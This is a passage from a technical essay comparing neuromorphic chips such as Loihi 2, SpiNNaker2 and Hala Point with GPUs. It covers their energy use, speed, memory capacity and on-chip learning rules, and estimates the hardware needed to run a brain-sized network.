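These differences would matter a great deal to anyone copying the brain's circuit. At 13 nJ each, 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second would draw 1.3 megawatts and cost $130 per hour at the electricity price Byrnes uses. At the RTX 4090's 74 nJ, the same operations would cost $740 per hour. His argument that energy hardly matters therefore depends on either a program that needs far fewer operations than a copy of the circuit or hardware that uses much less energy per operation.

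### A ring of neurons on SpiNNaker2

In July 2026, Nourse and Quinn reported a far larger advantage for a neuromorphic chip. Their network, which could control rhythmic robot movements such as walking, has a ring of neurons. Each neuron excites itself and inhibits all the others, so only one is active at a time, and its position represents an angle. Two other groups of neurons move the activity clockwise or anticlockwise around the ring.

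They ran 150 steps of the network on an RTX 4070 gaming card, an older four-core CPU and SpiNNaker2, with 4 to 512 neurons in the ring.

| | Time per step | Energy for 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2 | 5 to 12 microseconds | 0.3 to 0.8 mJ |
| RTX 4070 | 2.4 milliseconds | 15 to 18 J |
| CPU | 1.1 to 2.4 milliseconds | 2.1 to 2.6 J |

SpiNNaker2 was at least 200 times as fast as the GPU and used roughly 20,000 to 60,000 times less energy. But the GPU took about the same time for 4 neurons as for 512, so nearly all of that time must have been overhead. A ring of 512 neurons has about 262,000 connections, and a gaming card can read that many one-byte weights in less than a microsecond. Nourse and Quinn say they did not fully optimise the programs for each machine, though they expect SpiNNaker2 to keep its lead. It probably would for a single small network, but the size of the lead is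 a poor guide to what a GPU can do. They chose the settings for their own network by simulating many copies of it at once on a GPU.

These figures also leave out the energy used for interfacing, which includes preparing the network, loading it and reading back the results. SpiNNaker2 took the longest to do this and used 10 to 100 times as much interface energy as the CPU and GPU. Interfacing dominated the total because the 150 steps took less than two milliseconds. It would account for very little of the energy used by a robot that loaded its network once and ran it for hours.

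Such a robot would need software that doesn't exist yet. The network received its input as a list of spikes prepared in advance, and SpiNNaker2's software couldn't yet run this type of neuron in a loop with live feedback. Storing the list also took up so much memory that the largest ring had 524 neurons in a run of 150 steps but only 35 in a run of 5,000 steps.

The energy figure for SpiNNaker2 is partly an estimate. Nourse and Quinn measured the total energy for loading, running and unloading, then assigned the run a share based on how long it took. If the chip drew more power while running than while loading, this method understates the run's energy. The error is probably small compared with the gap, since a busy SpiNNaker2 draws only about two to five times as much power as a sleeping one.

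### A worm's nervous system on Loihi 2

In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) simulated a roundworm's nervous system. The full model has 302 neurons and 3,119 synapses. They stimulated two touch-sensing neurons near the tail and simulated 300 milliseconds of activity in 15,000 steps. They also tested a version with 18 neurons and one with only the two stimulated neurons, which are not connected to each other.

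For comparison, the models ran in NEURON, a simulator biologists use for detailed models of nerve cells, on the GPU of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin limited to 15 watts.

| Neurons | Time, Loihi 2 | Time, NEURON on Jetson | Energy, Loihi 2 | Energy, NEURON on Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.3 ms | 12.5 s | 12.2 mJ | 11.7 J |
| 18 | 24.2 ms | 18.6 s | 12.3 mJ | 18.1 J |
| 302 | 25.8 ms | 31.2 s | 13.1 mJ | 28.5 J |

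On the full model, Loihi 2 was 1,211 times as fast as the Jetson and used about 2,200 times less energy. The energy comparison favours the Jetson, because it includes Loihi 2's idle power but not the Jetson's. Loihi 2 drew about half as much power, so nearly all of its energy advantage comes from finishing sooner.

Much of that speed advantage comes from the choice of baseline. NEURON on a Jetson is not tuned GPU code for simple spiking neurons, and it needed 12.5 seconds to simulate two unconnected cells. A plain program that updated all 302 neurons and all 3,119 synapses at each of the 15,000 steps would make about 51 million updates. At 1 to 10 nanoseconds each, it would finish in 0.05 to 0.5 seconds on one ordinary processor core. Loihi 2 would be 2 to 20 times as fast as this program, which skips no updates.

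The two machines didn't run quite the same model either, since Loihi 2 used simpler neurons and synapses. The voltages correlated only moderately, at 0.43. Only the two stimulated neurons spiked on either machine, so the test shows little about how well Loihi 2 handles traffic among hundreds of active neurons.

It does show how quickly the chip can complete a step. Loihi 2 took about 1.7 microseconds per step, less than the minimum of 2.5 microseconds that Senk and colleagues cite for launching a single GPU kernel. For a very small network that has to respond within microseconds, this is an advantage even over a well-written GPU program. Neither the ring nor the worm study meets the stricter standard that Senk and colleagues set for neuromorphic systems in general, which is to outperform mass-produced CPUs and GPUs running the best possible software.

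### Does the timing of spikes matter?

Brains may use spikes because slow, noisy cells have no better way to send a signal over a distance. A chip can send a number instead, and even the neuromorphic chips Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 let messages carry numbers. Senk and colleagues point out that transistors switch so much faster than neurons that many simulated neurons can share one wire. If only a neuron's average firing rate matters, a program could replace its spikes with a number and update that number less often, as in a conventional recurrent network.

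The cortical model partly supports this view. A theory of whole populations of neurons predicts each population's average activity and the correlations between populations without simulating individual spikes. Giving all the synapses between two populations the same weight also leaves the benchmark's correlation measures unchanged. However, the model performs no task and its synapses don't learn. Senk and colleagues note that spike-based learning rules interact directly with the correlations, so a summary that is adequate for a fixed network might not be for one that learns.

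Brette and colleagues show how timing can affect learning. Their rule strengthens a synapse if its spike arrives shortly before the neuron fires and weakens it if the spike arrives shortly after. Suppose three spikes reach a neuron within one time step, and the first two are enough to make it fire. With exact timing, the rule strengthens the first two synapses and weakens the third. A clock-driven program treats all three spikes as arriving together at the end of the step, so it strengthens all three. In simulations of a neuron with 1,000 such synapses, whether some synapses grew stronger or weaker depended only on the precision of the simulation.

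This is good evidence that simulating that rule requires precise timing, but weaker evidence that intelligence does. The experiment didn't test whether the neuron learned anything useful, or whether exact times helped it learn better. Spike times also vary in a real brain, so a rule whose useful results depended on tiny differences in timing would be unreliable there too. The benefit of synaptic delays in the spoken-digit experiment suggests that coarser timing can still carry information, particularly in sound.

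Even if timing matters, the algorithm doesn't need an event-driven chip, because a clock-driven program can use shorter steps. In the million-neuron example, reducing the step from 1 to 0.1 milliseconds raises neuron updates from 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ per second and leaves synaptic operations at 10⁹ per second. The extra updates are regular and parallel, which suits a GPU. Completing 10,000 steps per second one after another is harder, but the RTX 4090 completed nearly 37,000 per second on the cortical model.

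## Learning on the chip: local rules and continual change

The synapses in the cortical model never change, so the card read weights at each of those steps but never wrote any. A brain-like learning algorithm would have to change its synapses while it ran. Most of today's networks don't have to do this, because engineers train them once, with a method that suits GPUs, and then freeze the weights.

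### Backpropagation through time

The standard way to train a recurrent network is backpropagation through time. The program runs the network forward over a whole sequence and stores every neuron's state at every step. It then compares the output with the target and works backwards from the last step to the first, calculating how much each neuron contributed to the error at each step. Finally it changes each weight:

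Δwᵢⱼ = −η × Σₜ dᵢ[t] × hⱼ[t−1]

Here η is the learning rate, and hⱼ[t−1] is the state of the sending neuron one step earlier. The term dᵢ[t] is how fast the total error grows as the input to neuron i at step t increases.

Computing this sum for all the weights takes one large matrix multiplication over all the time steps, which is what GPUs do best. The forward and backward passes still have to go step by step, but the weights stay fixed until the end, so the GPU can process hundreds of sequences as a batch. With 16-bit weights, the program reads four bytes per weight for each time step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In a batch of 500 sequences, that is 0.008 bytes per sequence.

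The method needs a lot of memory to store the states: 10 GB for 10,000 neurons, 1,000 steps and 500 sequences at two bytes per state, compared with 0.2 GB for the network's 100 million weights. Shoesmith, Knight and colleagues (2025) confirmed by measurement in *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* that the memory for stored states grows in proportion to the number of steps. An agent that learns throughout its life has no last step to work backwards from, so its programmer would have to cut its experience into blocks.

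*Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues, 2025) lists this division into blocks as one of three features that make the method implausible as an account of the brain. The other two are that a synapse needs information from distant parts of the network, and that errors must travel back through connections with the same weights as the forward ones.

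### Three-factor rules

The simplest local rules use only the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects. Such rules cannot solve supervised tasks by themselves, according to *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (2026), because nothing tells the synapse whether the result was any good. A three-factor rule adds a signal that does, such as a reward or an error. The signal usually arrives late, so each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of its recent part in the activity:

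eᵢⱼ[t] = γ × eᵢⱼ[t−1] + (activity of sender j) × (activity of receiver i)

Δwᵢⱼ[t] = η × M[t] × eᵢⱼ[t]

M is the global signal, and γ sets how fast the trace decays. Suppose two connected neurons are active together once, which sets the trace to 1. A reward of M = 1 arrives 500 one-millisecond steps later. If γ is 0.999, the trace will have fallen to 0.61 by then, and with a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.0061. A punishment of M = −1 would lower it by the same amount, and a synapse whose neurons had been silent would not change.

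The best-known rule of this kind for spiking networks is eligibility propagation, or e-prop. It gives each neuron its own error signal instead of one signal for the whole network, and it approximates the weight changes that backpropagation through time would make. It needs no backward pass, so the network can learn while it runs. Some rules that use traces are only partly local. *TESS* (2025) points out that earlier methods used traces to handle delays in time but still passed errors back from layer to layer.

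### Bytes per synapse

A GPU that updates every trace at every step must read the weight and the trace from memory, then write both back. At 16 bits each, that moves eight bytes per synapse per step, compared with two for running the network without learning. Storing each value in 8 bits would often be too imprecise, because small changes would round to zero.

The total is four times as large even for a dense network, and the increase is far greater for a sparse one. A program that only runs the network can skip the synapses of silent neurons, but during learning the traces on those synapses keep decaying. Shoesmith and colleagues, who develop GPU software for spiking networks, found that e-prop could train competitive classifiers but took a lot of computation, because it updated a trace on every connection at every step and so lost the benefit of sparse activity. Batching does not help with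 the traces either, because each copy of the network receives its own input and therefore has its own traces, even if all the copies share their weights.

A program can avoid most of this work by leaving a trace alone until it is needed, then calculating how far it has decayed. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues rewrote e-prop so that a synapse does its learning calculations only when a spike arrives. They note that a typical neuron in the human cortex fires about three times per second, so a synapse simulated in steps of 0.1 milliseconds goes about 3,000 steps between spikes. Even a reward that affects every synapse can be applied later, because a changed weight makes no difference until the next spike arrives. Their version learned as well as the original, and they ran it in simulated networks of up to 2 million neurons.

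The table compares these methods for a network with 10 billion synapses, one-millisecond steps and three spikes per second, on a card that moves 10¹² bytes per second.

| | Bytes per synapse per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Running only, reading every weight | 2 | 20 ms |
| Running only, skipping silent neurons | 0.006 | 0.06 ms |
| Three-factor rule, updating every trace | 8 | 80 ms |
| Three-factor rule, updating only on spikes | 0.024 | 0.24 ms |
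| Backpropagation through time, batch of 500 | 0.008 per sequence | 0.08 ms per sequence |

If synapses were updated only on spikes, the card would have enough bandwidth to keep up with real time. These times are lower limits, because they assume that each neuron's outgoing synapses are stored side by side and they leave out the arithmetic. When a spike arrives, the program has to update the synapse for what its target neuron has done since the last update. But it stores that history once per neuron rather than once per synapse, so this step mainly takes arithmetic, and a GPU has spare capacity for that. The weights and traces would also fill 40 GB, so the network would need two gaming cards.

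A neuromorphic chip can instead update the trace where it is stored. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes how Loihi 2 does this. Each synapse has three programmable numbers, including its weight, and a learning engine beside the memory in each core updates them using signals available in that core. The chip still has to read and write the numbers, but they never leave the core, and all the cores work at the same time. This ability also matters legally, because one export-control definition depends on whether hardware can change its own weights.

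### Learning household objects on Loihi 2

Hajizada and colleagues released their study in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They describe their system as the first on Loihi 2 to learn continually from one sample at a time. Intel funded the work.

The task was to recognise 40 object categories in videos made for robotics research. The system saw each video frame once, predicted the category, and learned from the correct answer before the next frame arrived. In the "1-shot" test, the categories came one after another, with one 60-frame clip for each. A network that learns this way easily forgets the early categories while it learns the later ones. The "25-shot" test had 25 rounds, each with one clip per category, for a total of about 60,000 frames.

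EfficientNet-B0, a pretrained image network with frozen weights, did most of the visual processing on an ordinary GPU, turning each frame into 1,280 numbers. Loihi 2 trained only the last layer, which had room for 300 neurons with 1,280 synapses each, or 384,000 in total. That layer used 41 of the chip's 128 cores.

Each neuron in this layer stores a prototype, an example of what some object looks like, in its incoming weights. The more closely a new frame resembles the prototype, the sooner the neuron fires, and the first to fire suppresses the others. If none fires within 11 time steps, the frame counts as new, and an unused neuron copies it. The full learning rule also adjusts the winning neuron after each answer:

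Δw = α × (r × x − |r| × y × w)

Here x is the input, y is its similarity to the prototype, α is the neuron's own learning rate, and r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first term moves the prototype towards the input or away from it. The second term keeps the weights from growing without limit. A conventional program would do this by rescaling all the weights after every update.

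The chip didn't run this full rule because its software didn't yet allow it. Instead, it wrote each prototype once and froze it, and when it gave a wrong answer, it stored another. This took about twice as many prototypes. Its continual learning was therefore closer to memorising examples than to gradually adjusting weights. The full rule ran only in simulation, where 8-bit weights lowered its accuracy by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, because after a few updates most changes were smaller than the smallest step an 8-bit weight can take.

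The researchers compared the chip with four conventional methods on the GPU and the six-core CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano. One was the same prototype method without spikes. A second kept one average per category, and the most accurate method, streaming discriminant analysis, also tracked how the features vary together. The fourth, replay, stored 800 past samples and trained on 50 of them with each new one. The times and energies are for one prediction and one update, and the energy includes idle power.

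| Method | Hardware | Accuracy, 1-shot | Accuracy, 25-shot | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking prototypes | Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Prototypes | Jetson GPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| | Jetson CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| One average per category | Jetson GPU | 53.1% | 84.5% | 1.60 ms | 11.02 mJ |
| | Jetson CPU | 53.1% | 84.5% | 0.73 ms | 4.84 mJ |
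| Replay | Jetson GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| | Jetson CPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 5.35 ms | 47.47 mJ |
| Discriminant analysis | Jetson GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |
| | Jetson CPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 5.74 ms | 55.04 mJ |

The abstract highlights the comparison with replay on the GPU, where Loihi 2 was 7.3 times as fast and used 341 times less energy. The comparison with the prototype method on the Jetson's CPU is a better test of the hardware, because both machines run nearly the same algorithm. In that comparison, Loihi 2 was only 1.6 times as fast but still used 70 times less energy.

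It did this while performing more than six times as much arithmetic as the prototype method on the Jetson. The four methods differed almost a hundredfold in the number of operations, but their GPU times differed by a factor of only 1.7, because launching the work took most of the time. The GPU's 8-bit units couldn't help because they accept only dense matrix multiplications with large batches, and these methods mostly make small changes to lists of numbers, one sample at a time. Faster units would probably have made little difference to a problem this small, and switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers didn't speed up any of the methods.

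The energy advantage looks real for the learning step, but that step is a small part of the total work. The efficient 8-bit version of the image network took 2.4 milliseconds per frame on the Jetson's GPU and used 6.7 millijoules above idle. Adding the prototype method on the CPU brings the total to 2.9 milliseconds and 7.1 millijoules. Running the learning on Loihi 2 instead would save about 7% of the time and 6% of the energy, before counting the time and energy needed to move data between the two chips. The saving would be larger if the image network had to keep learning too, but nobody has tried that on Loihi 2.

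The speed and energy figures also don't quite correspond to the 25-shot accuracy, because they come from a network with room for 300 prototypes, while an emulation of the chip needed about 1,300 to reach 90% accuracy. Every neuron inhibits all the others, so the number of connections grows with the square of the number of neurons, and Hajizada and colleagues expect to reach the chip's limits at a few thousand neurons.

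Their tests of the learning engine show that updating synapses in place also takes time. When the engine ran at all 20 time steps of a sample instead of once, the sample took 5.6 times as long. This implies that each run took about 0.08 milliseconds to go through the network's roughly 470,000 learnable synapses, or about 6 billion synapses per second. A gaming card could go through 125 billion per second at eight bytes each. But Loihi 2 drew only about 0.15 watts, so it updated far more synapses per joule. The engine also read every learnable synapse each time it ran, even though only the winning neuron needed to learn, so a GPU program that waits for spikes can skip work that Loihi 2 cannot.

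### Training on SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker2 can run any learning rule its programmers write, since its neurons and synapses are software. *SpiNNaker2* (2024) reports a test in which e-prop trained a network to sort spoken words into 12 categories. The network got 91.1% right while learning from one sample at a time. E-prop needed 682 KB of memory, 20% less than the 859 KB that backpropagation through time needs. The processors exchanged only spikes until the last time step, when they also received the output error.

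Speed was much less encouraging in later tests on the finished chip. Scholze and colleagues report that training with e-prop took 500 hours, compared with just under two hours on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. They calculate that SpiNNaker2 used an eighth as much energy as the V100, but they count only the share of idle power that matches the part of the chip in use. A whole chip with its processors in sleep mode for 500 hours would use about 118 watt-hours, roughly what a V100 drawing 60 watts would use in two hours. The true saving could therefore be much smaller.

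Training small networks with event-based backpropagation, which is not a local rule, used 31% as much energy per step on SpiNNaker2 as on an RTX 4070. For these networks, the chip's energy advantage doesn't seem to depend on learning being local.

### Training on GPUs and copying to the chip

Researchers usually train spiking networks on GPUs and then copy the weights to a neuromorphic chip. Shoesmith and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 to 1,024 neurons to recognise spoken words, rounded the weights from 32 bits to 8, and loaded them onto Loihi 2 with almost no loss of accuracy. They used an event-based form of backpropagation through time that stores a neuron's state only when it spikes. Its memory use stayed roughly constant as they divided the recordings into more time steps, and beyond about 500 steps it trained faster than the GPU program they compared it with.

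Scholze and colleagues likewise trained their gesture-recognition network in PyTorch. It classified 94.0% of gestures correctly in PyTorch and 92.0% on SpiNNaker2, although the chip received only the first second of gestures that last about six. GPUs are clearly good enough for training a spiking network that stays fixed afterward, but these results provide little evidence about a network that must keep learning after it leaves the GPU.

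The largest spiking models were also trained on GPUs. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, which they trained on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They started from Qwen2.5, an existing transformer, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, by their estimate roughly 2% of what training from scratch would need. The models perform about as well as comparable transformers.

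To make this work on GPUs, the neurons have no time dimension and no leak. The number of spikes is a neuron's activation divided by a threshold and rounded, so an activation of 2.4 with a threshold of 0.8 becomes the integer 3. A GPU multiplies by 3 in one step, while a neuromorphic chip could send three separate spikes. About 69% of the possible spikes are absent.

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to convert a newer Qwen model into a language model with 5 billion weights and a second version that also handles images. The two conversions took about 6,600 hours of A100 time, or nine days on 32 GPUs, and the language model kept over 95% of the original's average score. According to the paper, ordinary spiking neurons, with their nonlinear recurrence and all-or-nothing signals, are poorly suited to large-scale training on GPUs. In simulation, neuromorphic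 hardware used 46 to 48% less power than conventional 8-bit circuits, a far smaller saving than the hundredfold gaps in the small tests.

Both SpikingBrain projects show that a large model can use spiking and still run on GPUs. They are weak evidence about brain-like learning algorithms, because both projects trained their models with backpropagation and took most of the models' knowledge from a transformer.

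### Local learning without neuromorphic chips

Predictive coding is better evidence that a local rule can run on a GPU. Each layer predicts the activity of the next. The neurons adjust their activity over several rounds to reduce the prediction errors, and then each weight changes according to the error on one side of it and the activity on the other. The weights stay fixed during these rounds and no synapse needs a trace, so the GPU can process many examples together as dense matrices. In *μPC* (2025), Francesco Innocenti, El Mehdi Achour and Christopher Buckley trained such networks with up to 128 layers on simple image-classification tasks.

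The rounds make training slower. Each one takes about two matrix multiplications per layer, so 20 rounds and a weight update take about 41, compared with three for ordinary backpropagation. A chip that ran the rounds more efficiently would have an advantage, but a GPU needs only roughly 14 times as much computation as it does for backpropagation, and developers can make up for that by buying more GPU time.

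Monty, the Thousand Brains group's software, runs on ordinary CPUs, without GPUs or neuromorphic chips. It learns an object by moving a sensor over the surface and storing what it finds at each location, so it adds points to a map instead of adjusting millions of weights. Its standard tests use 77 household objects, which is a long way from general AI, and a much larger version might need faster hardware. But Monty is based on a theory of the cortex, and it learns continually without synapse-by-synapse updates.

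### Mortal computation

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of backpropagation, described hardware that would have to learn on the chip. Making digital chips behave identically takes a great deal of energy, but it lets the same program and weights work on all of them. Hinton suggested giving this up and using analogue circuits, which could compute with much less power. Manufacturers could make them cheaply and tolerate differences between devices, but each device would have to learn to use its own particular circuits.

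The learned weights would then be useless on any other device, and the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation". Training a new device to imitate the old one's answers could still transfer the knowledge, but that is much slower than copying a file.

The most extreme examples are networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves. Rager and Webster explain in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that manufacturers could make them by letting a drop of liquid full of nanowires dry on a surface, and that every device would have different wiring. They still expect an external digital computer to do the training at first, by adjusting the signals it feeds into the device. Mortal hardware would thus need to be trained device by device, though not necessarily with a local learning rule.

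Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are digital, so they don't have this limit. Timing can vary slightly on SpiNNaker2 when its processors fall behind, and Scholze and colleagues don't guarantee that two runs will match exactly, but the stored weights have the same effect on every chip. An owner could train one network on GPUs and load it onto any number of these chips, although the copies' weights would diverge if each copy kept learning.

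## Could neuromorphic machines hold a large model?

A trained network can run on neuromorphic chips only if it fits in their memory. One Loihi 2 chip holds at most 17 million one-byte weights, while even small language models have hundreds of millions. Engineers have therefore joined hundreds or thousands of chips into larger machines.

### The largest machines

Intel put 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, and delivered the first one to Sandia National Laboratories in the US (Intel, 2024). Zhejiang University followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, also known as Wukong, which has 960 Darwin 3 chips across 15 servers (江, 2025, *突破性进展!国际首台,研制成功*). The university designed the chips with the research institute Zhejiang Lab.

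The SpiNNaker2 machine at TU Dresden has far more chips, 35,000 according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). The newest large machine is JUBIS, at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre. It has 656,640 processors on 4,320 SpiNNaker2 chips, according to Peddie's *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (2026). Its maker, Sparxity, was called SpiNNcloud until October 2026.

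| | Hala Point | Darwin Monkey | TU Dresden | JUBIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In operation | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Chips | 1,152 Loihi 2 | 960 Darwin 3 | 35,000 SpiNNaker2 | 4,320 SpiNNaker2 |
| Manufacturing process | Intel 4 | 22 nm | 22 nm | 22 nm |
| Neurons | 1.15 billion | over 2 billion | up to 5 billion | up to 650 million |
| Synapses | 128 billion | over 100 billion | up to 500 billion | up to 62 billion |
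| Power | up to 2.6 kW | about 2 kW | about 70 kW | about 9 kW |

The neuron, synapse and power figures for the two SpiNNaker2 machines are calculated from those for one chip: 150,000 neurons, 92 KB per processor for one-byte weights, and two watts. They leave out external memory and cooling. Neither machine could reach its maximum number of neurons and of synapses at once, because the two share memory.

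Makers usually advertise the number of neurons, but synapses take up most of the memory. Hala Point has room for about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey for about 50, while a human brain has more than 1,000. The Zhejiang team's comparison of Darwin Monkey to a macaque's brain is based only on the number of neurons.

Intel's neuromorphic research page lists no successor to Loihi 2, which is five years old. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants a new architecture modelled on the brain, possibly a neuromorphic one, but expects to spend 10 to 15 years building it.

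### Hala Point in bytes

Hala Point's 140,544 cores have up to 128 KB of synaptic memory each, or about 18 GB in total, which is less than the 24 GB on a single RTX 4090. The 128 billion synapses in the table therefore get little more than one bit each. At one byte per weight, Hala Point could hold the SpikingBrain model with 7 billion weights but not the one with 76 billion, and GPT-3 would need about ten Hala Points.

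Intel says the machine performs 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional networks. It tested the machine on a network with 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, which would normally require 62 billion weights. Intel kept one weight in ten, and about a tenth of the neurons were active at a time. The input was random noise, so the test did not measure how well the machine performs a task.

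The headline speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second must include operations that the chips skipped, because Intel puts the machine's capacity at 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, which is 0.76 quadrillion operations if each one counts as a multiplication and an addition. Skipping work is an advantage, but the headline speed isn't directly comparable with a GPU's dense speed.

Some networks also need more memory than their distinct weights alone would take up. If a network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, every Loihi 2 core that uses them needs its own copy. In simulations by Oh and Lee, one spiking vision transformer needed 16 times as many chips because of these copies as its neurons and distinct weights required. The largest network they simulated had 335 million neurons and took up 1,406 chips, more than Hala Point has. Reusing one edge detector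 across an image, as in Byrnes's example, would therefore save much less memory on these chips than on a GPU.

Darwin Monkey has run a brain-like version of a DeepSeek language model, which Zhejiang University says could reason, write and solve mathematical problems. This was probably a much smaller DeepSeek model, because the company's main models at the time had 671 billion weights, several times the machine's roughly 100 billion synapses.

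### Scaling up to 10¹⁴ synapses

If a brain-like algorithm did need 10¹⁴ synapses, which Byrnes disputes, it would fill about 780 Hala Points at Intel's figure of 128 billion synapses per machine. Those machines would draw up to 2 megawatts. The same network would fill 1,000 Darwin Monkey machines, which would also draw 2 megawatts. But at roughly one bit per synapse, about 520 gaming cards could hold it and would draw 0.2 megawatts.

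At one byte per weight, the comparison looks like this:

| | Weight memory | Number needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 18 GB | 5,400 | 14 MW |
| SpiNNaker2 chip, on-chip memory | 14 MB | 7 million | 14 MW |
| SpiNNaker2 chip, external memory | 8 GB | 12,500 | 0.03 MW, without the memory |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 4,200 | 1.9 MW |
| Crescent Island | 160 GB | 625 | 0.2 MW |
| Crescent Island, largest version | 480 GB | 210 | 0.07 MW |

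The RTX 4090 row uses the card's maximum rating of 450 watts. Crescent Island is an Intel GPU for running AI models. Mohan and Jiang (2026), in *Crescent Island*, list it at 350 watts and say that other manufacturers can build versions with up to 480 GB. The last row is calculated as if the extra memory used no additional power. Intel chose low-power memory of the type used in phones and laptops, which is slower than HBM but lets one processor hold far more data.

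A machine that can hold the weights may still be too slow to use them. Cannell estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. If each operation requires reading one byte from memory, each of 210 Crescent Island cards would have to read about 480 GB per second, roughly half of what an RTX 4090 can read. Scattered reads could easily multiply that traffic, so the estimate that assumes more cards with less memory each is safer.

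Hala Point, by contrast, has too little memory for its speed. Intel puts its memory bandwidth at 16 petabytes per second, as much as 16,000 RTX 4090s combined. Together, the 5,400 machines could perform 2 × 10¹⁸ synaptic operations per second, some 20,000 times as many as the brain. To get enough memory to run one brain-sized network at human speed, an owner would have to buy far more speed than the network would use.

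That speed would be useful to someone who wanted the network to work faster than a person. Intel says Hala Point can run its full 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. If thousands of linked machines could maintain that speed, 14 megawatts would power 20 times as much work. They might not, because links between chips are slower than links within them. Hala Point can move 3.5 petabytes per second between cores but only 5 terabytes per second between chips, 1/700 as much.

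SpiNNaker2 does best in the table when the weights are stored in external memory instead of beside its processors. With 8 GB of external memory per chip, 12,500 chips could hold the network. At their peak rate, they would handle only about a quarter of the brain's synaptic operations, so running the network in real time would take about 56,000 chips. Sparxity reports that 70,000 have been built (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). Excluding the memory, the 56,000 chips would draw about 0.1 megawatts, which is competitive with GPUs. But this assumes that the synapses each spike activates are stored together in external memory. If a neuron's 1,000 or so connections led to 1,000 different chips, every spike would trigger 1,000 tiny reads, and the slow memory interfaces would delay the whole computation.

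Today's neuromorphic machines could already hold a model of the size Byrnes estimates. His original estimate was 10 GB, which would fit in one Hala Point, and his revised estimate was 100 GB, which would take six. Together, the six would draw 16 kilowatts and use about $1.60 of electricity per hour.

### Why on-chip memory takes so much area

A cell of SRAM, the usual memory on a logic chip, needs six transistors, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. Manufacturers build the capacitor vertically, so it takes up hardly any area.

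The densest DRAM chips hold roughly 0.3 to 0.4 billion bits per square millimetre, so storing 10¹⁴ one-byte weights would take two to three square metres of DRAM. In TSMC's 5-nanometre process, where each SRAM cell covers 0.021 square micrometres, the cells for the same weights would cover 17 square metres. Loihi 2 chips would take more than 190 square metres, because they also contain neuron circuits, routers, wiring and other memory. Dividing the memory among many small cores adds to the area, since each block of memory needs its own circuits for finding and reading a bit.

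DRAM needs a different manufacturing process from fast logic, so a designer can't simply put it beside every core. Waiting for smaller SRAM won't help much either, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. The cells in TSMC's main 3-nanometre process are about the same size as those in its 5-nanometre process.

### Dense arithmetic with weights on the chip

Several companies have built chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory but don't use spikes. IBM's 2023 NorthPole chip was developed from TrueNorth, an earlier spiking chip. It has 256 cores with 224 MB of memory in total, no external DRAM, and circuits for dense low-precision matrix multiplication. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole chips.

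Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM and reads it at up to 80 terabytes per second, about 80 times the bandwidth of an RTX 4090. It takes more than 300 of the chips to hold a language model with 70 billion one-byte weights. Groq's compiler plans every movement of data in advance. That works well for dense networks, where the weights needed at each step are known beforehand, but would work poorly for irregular spikes. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, so GPU makers can evidently adopt this kind of design.

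Cerebras avoids many of the slow links between chips by making each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM with 21 petabytes per second of bandwidth. The cores start work when data arrives and can skip zeros, which makes the WSE-3 the closest of the three to a neuromorphic chip. But storing 10¹⁴ one-byte weights in SRAM would take about 2,300 wafers, which would draw about 52 megawatts at roughly 23 kilowatts per system.

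These chips are good evidence that storing weights beside the processors can pay off commercially for large models, even without spikes. A brain-like algorithm limited mainly by bandwidth might run well on machines already sold for running transformers.

### Peking University's phase-change chip

A memory cell smaller than SRAM that could sit beside the processors would let a chip hold more weights. One candidate is phase-change memory. A pulse of heat switches a small piece of material between a crystalline state, which conducts electricity well, and a disordered one, which conducts poorly. States in between can represent a weight. If the input is a voltage, the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. The memory thus performs multiply-accumulate operations without reading out the weights.

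In July 2026, a team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a 40-nanometre chip of this type in *Science*. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that it was up to 478 times faster than NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, at reconstructing the folded surface of the cortex as a smooth three-dimensional model. The chip modelled the brain's shape rather than copying how it learns, and the speed-up is no evidence of how fast the chip could train a network.

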